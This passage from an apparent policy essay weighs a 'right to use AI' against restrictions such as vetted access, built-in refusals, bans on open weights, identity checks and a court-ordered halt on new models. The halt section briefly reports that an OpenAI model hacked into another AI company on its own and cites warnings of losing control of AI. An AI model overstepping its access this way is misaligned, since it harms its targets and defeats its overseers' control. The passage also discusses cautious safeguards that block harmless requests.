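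Security specialists approved to use models without the usual filters accept closer monitoring in exchange, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026). The ongoing conversation is what most plausibly counts as part of the user's mind, so monitoring could intrude on an approved user more than a refusal intrudes on a rejected one. A strong right to use AI would require limits on who can read the conversations and for how long.

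Built-in refusals affect far more people. When Fable 5 was released in June, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered questions about certain sensitive topics in its place, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic made these safeguards cautious and admitted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They activated in less than 5 percent of sessions on average.

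An average like this can hide large differences between users. Suppose 1,000 people each have 20 sessions a month, and the safeguards activate in 4 percent of all sessions, or 800. If 40 of those people are studying computer security and the safeguards activate in every one of their sessions, they account for all 800, and the other 960 people never encounter the safeguards.

An update that adds a refusal may interfere with something those students already think with, though they still get a weaker model's answer. A weak right would probably allow the refusal, because the danger is serious and most people lose nothing. Under a strong right, a government that required the refusal would have to show that it could not restrict use more narrowly, for example by letting a university vouch for its students. If Anthropic adds the refusal on its own initiative, a right that binds only the government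 gives the students no claim, and they would have to rely on a moral right.

The illegal resellers that the NCSC describes are one reason to check customers' identities, because the AI company can't easily trace a criminal who buys access from a reseller. Checks would make reselling harder, although resellers could pay people with genuine documents to open accounts.

An identification requirement would cost most users only their anonymity, but that can be a serious loss. A dissident may stop using an assistant to avoid appearing on a list, and someone without documents may have to stop. A right to use AI, even a strong one, would allow a rule requiring identification before a model can probe computer networks. It would probably not allow the same rule for people who want to discuss their divorce, because that would burden millions of harmless conversations for little benefit.

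### Models at home and models on a company's servers

A government can act against an open-weight model before or after its developer publishes it. A ban on publication binds developers but lets people keep older models they have already downloaded. The decision to publish is unusually important because, as AsiaOne points out, the developer can do much less afterwards to limit access, monitor use or improve safeguards.

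A ban on publishing model weights also has drawbacks. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. But Solaiman observes that the largest open-weight models are too expensive to run for some researchers and for some people who would do harm. Publishing such a model may therefore help and endanger the public less than it would if everyone who could download it could also run it.

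Draft export controls that China proposed in October 2026 show how a rule could be narrower than a ban on all powerful open-weight models. They would forbid exports of AI technology for generating malware, but only restrict exports of tools for finding vulnerabilities. Malware generators have few legitimate uses, while defenders need to find vulnerabilities as much as attackers do. A strong right to use AI would favour rules that make this kind of distinction.

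The user's claim is strongest against a ban on running a model at home, because nobody else has to keep that model working. Such a ban is also the most intrusive to enforce. Copies of the weights are ordinary files, so officials would have to search people's computers or require software that reports what is on them. Either method could expose the private conversations of people who never had the banned model. Careful criminals would hide their copies or rent servers abroad. If law-abiding users bear most of the burden and criminals keep using the model, the ban is unjustified even if the right is weak, because it does little to achieve its aim.

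For now, the strongest open-weight models are too large to run on most home computers. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights consist of roughly 3 trillion numbers, which would fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, far more than an ordinary home computer has. Most people who run such models need servers, so a government could place duties on companies that rent out servers before it considered entering anyone's home. This would work less well if small models became equally dangerous.

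Hosted models are much easier to control than models people run at home. A company can refuse one request or close one account, and it can reverse a mistaken decision the next day. Hosted models need some control because they are so easy to use. Solaiman mentions a man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck on 1 January 2025 after working on his plans with ChatGPT, which takes no technical skill to use. But a company that can spot such a plan can also read everyone else's conversations, so a limit on a hosted model may restrict users less than a ban on running models at home and still expose more of what they think.

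Even a strong right to use AI could permit a ban on running a model at home if one copy could help a single person kill thousands. The government would have a compelling reason for the ban and perhaps no milder alternative, since punishment would come too late and there might be no defence to improve. It would still have to enforce the ban with as little intrusion as possible, for example by getting a warrant to search a particular suspect's computer instead of scanning everyone's.

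### A halt to development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. They argue that the companies break California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They also warn that people could permanently lose control of systems broadly as intelligent as humans. That July, one of OpenAI's models had hacked into another AI company on its own.

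A halt on new models would not interfere with anyone's extended mind, though it sounds like the most drastic measure, because existing assistants would keep running. But if the order treated a repaired version of an old model as a new one, users might have to keep thinking with a system that had known faults. The court could avoid this by exempting repairs.

The main losses would fall on people who would have benefited from better models, such as patients who need new treatments. These losses could be enormous, and they should count in the decision even though they don't interfere with anyone's mind. The halt would also bind only five companies, leaving Moonshot and others free to continue, so it might delay the benefits more than the danger. Supporters can reply that the five include the leading developers, and that slowing them would give everyone more time to work on safety.

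Under a strong right to new systems, the nonprofits would have to explain why no milder measure would work. Florida proposed one in September, when it asked a judge in its own case against OpenAI to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the request was still pending in November. After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards. That makes it harder to argue that a pause is impractical, though a voluntary pause by one company takes much less from the public than a court order against five.

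### How the measures compare

The last two columns of the table assume that the right covers new systems. If it covers only existing extensions, the measures marked "No" do not infringe it.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Does it touch an existing extension? | Under a weak right | Under a strong right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Large developers | No | Permissible | Permissible |
| Testing before release | Developers | No | Permissible | Permissible if prompt and aimed at serious dangers |
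| Vetted access | Developers and applicants | Only if an approved user loses access | Permissible | Permissible with fair criteria and an appeal |
| Built-in refusals | Developers, though all users feel the effects | Sometimes, if an update adds them | Usually permissible | Permissible only if well targeted |
| Removal of dangerous training data | Developers | No | Permissible | Permissible if limited to dangerous material |
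| Ban on publishing weights | Developers | No | Depends on the model | Needs evidence of grave danger |
| Ban on running weights | Anyone with a copy | Yes, for some users | Rarely permissible | Permissible only to prevent extreme harm |
| Identity checks | Providers and users | Only for users who cannot or will not identify themselves | Permissible for risky functions | Permissible for risky functions, but not for all use |
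| Halt to development | The companies named in the order | No, if existing models keep running | Depends on the size and likelihood of the danger | Needs evidence that oversight and testing would not suffice |

### A worked example

Invented numbers can show how the strength of a right might change a decision. Suppose a hosted model could help someone cause a $20 billion incident, and a proposed restriction would lower the chance of that happening over the next year from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The restriction would prevent an expected loss of 0.005 × $20 billion, or $100 million. It would also cost each of the model's 10 million users $5 in lost time, or $50 million in total.

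The restriction passes an unweighted comparison because it prevents $100 million in losses and costs users $50 million. If a strong right makes each dollar users lose count three times, their loss counts as $150 million, and the restriction fails.

A version that limits only the model's riskiest functions to vetted users does better, because it burdens 1 million users instead of 10 million and keeps 80 percent of the benefit.

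| | Restriction on all users | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented | $100 million | $80 million |
| Users' loss | $50 million | $5 million |
| Users' loss, counted threefold | $150 million | $15 million |

Vetted access passes whether or not users have a right to use AI. Even without that right, it would be better than the wider restriction, which would prevent another $20 million in expected harm but cost another $45 million. In this example, the right makes a difference only if vetted access is impossible or nobody has thought of it. The main practical effect of a strong right may therefore be to force officials to look for better-designed rules.

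The figure of three is arbitrary. The wider restriction fails once users' losses count more than twice as much as other losses, while vetted access fails only once they count more than sixteen times as much. Many defenders of rights would also reject multiplying losses, because they think a right limits which trade-offs a government may make.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The chance of an incident matters more in this example than the strength of the right, but it is also the least certain number because there is no long record of AI disasters from which to estimate it. If every probability were ten times lower, the wider restriction would prevent only $10 million in expected harm and would fail even without a multiplier on users' losses. If every probability were ten times higher, it would prevent $1 billion and pass easily, even with users' losses counted threefold.

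The example also assumes that attackers who lose the model have no substitute and that defenders do not need it. If half of the attackers switched to an equally useful open-weight model, the benefit might fall to $50 million, and the wider restriction would only break even. If defenders also missed flaws they would have found with the model, the restriction would do more harm than good.

A loss of $50 million across 10 million people averages $5 each, but 1,000 of them could lose $20,000 each while the rest lose about $3. Those 1,000 may include people who cannot easily replace the system, and these are the people a right over the mind is supposed to protect. A government could exempt or compensate them, but it would not think to do so if it looked only at the total.

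The people an incident would harm also have rights. If a hospital patient's losses also count threefold, the benefit rises to $300 million, and the wider restriction passes again. A defender of the user can answer that the government would impose the user's loss, while criminals would cause the patient's, and that a government should be more reluctant to harm people than to leave a risk in place. This is a reason to give the user's loss some extra weight, but governments also have a duty to protect people from violence, so the patient's loss should probably get some extra weight too.

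A government can lift a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary, but a developer cannot recall published model weights, and deaths in an attack are permanent. This favours caution when a mistake would be hard to reverse. Restrictions can have permanent effects too. A patient may die while a treatment is delayed, and a government that has built a system for inspecting home computers may later use it for other purposes.

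A price of $20 billion does not help us weigh the risk of civilisation ending. Swenson reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly" at one in four. If he is even roughly right, a small reduction in that risk would outweigh almost any loss to users, however strong their right. Critics worry that anyone could then justify any restriction by imagining a large enough disaster. A sensible safeguard is to ask for a plausible account of how the model could cause the disaster and how the restriction would prevent it.

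### Who should bear the burden of proof

When nobody can show how dangerous a model is, the side with the burden of proof loses. The eight US states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 want the developer to bear that burden. According to Claims Journal, they asked for an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. The San Francisco nonprofits similarly complain that no other industry may treat its unsafe products "as inevitable".

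There are good reasons to make developers show that their models are safe enough. Developers create the risk and profit from it, and they know more about their models than anyone else. The people who would suffer if someone used a model to attack a power grid never agreed to the risk. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe enough before they sell it, and hardly anyone thinks regulators should have to prove it dangerous instead.

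But a drug trial can measure the effects of a fixed dose on a particular illness, while people use a general AI model for almost anything, so no test can prove that it will never cause serious harm. If "ensure" means certainty, the states' condition amounts to a ban.

Officials who don't have to produce evidence can also more easily use safety as an excuse to punish a company or silence its users. Noble and McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, argue in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (2026) that the Trump administration's approach to AI safety has been haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst. They object in particular to the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic. The risk of such misuse is one reason to make the government prove its case, as Montana's law does. Bye and Kuhlmann would likewise place the burden of proof on the institution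 that interrupts people's thinking, and those people rarely have access to the evidence against the system they use.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if the burden of proof depends on whether people already use the model. Before release, nobody has built their thinking around it, and the developer can run tests that no one else can. A government can reasonably require the developer to show that it has looked for specific grave dangers and that its safeguards withstand serious attempts to defeat them. Once people rely on the model, a government that wants to take it away should have to produce evidence of harm and explain why a milder measure would not work.

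New evidence may suggest that a widely used model is dangerous when proof would take months. Waiting for proof could be disastrous, but permanently withdrawing the model on suspicion would be unfair to its users. A temporary limit is a reasonable compromise. The government would publish as much of its evidence as it safely could, the company would preserve users' conversations and saved memories, and the limit would end on a fixed date unless the government had proved by then that the model is dangerous.

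A temporary limit works for a hosted model because the company can switch functions off and on again. It works much less well for an open-weight model, since copies remain on computers that neither the developer nor the government controls. Developers should therefore face a higher burden of proof for publishing a model's weights than for hosting the same model, even if the test results are identical.
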